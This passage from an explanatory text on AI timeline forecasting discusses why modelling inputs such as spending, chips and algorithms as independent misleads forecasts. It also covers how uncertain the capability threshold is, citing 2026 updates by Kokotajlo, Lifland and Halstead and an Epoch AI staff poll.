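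A second error is to treat the inputs as independent. Epoch's 2023 model drew the growth of spending, chips and algorithms separately in each simulated future, so slow growth in one often coincided with fast growth in another. In reality, investors who lose confidence cut the budgets for training runs and experiments together. The chip halt in the earlier table delays the milestone by one year if algorithms keep improving at 2.8× a year, but by about two years if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. Links between inputs can also bring dates forward, as in Davidson's model, where better AI both raises spending and speeds up research.

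Forecasters know less about the threshold than about any other input, and their estimates of it change with their impressions of the latest model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had cut the required time horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one after seeing how good Claude Opus 4.6 was. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

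By August the group doubted the time-horizon measure itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Epoch AI's model depends on a similar guess about how many times slower a human judge is than an ideal one at spotting machine-written text. In a poll of Epoch's staff, the median answer was 53, with a range from about 10 to 290.

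At recent growth rates, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts the forecast date by about a year. Once budgets and run lengths stop growing, the same error shifts it by 20 months.
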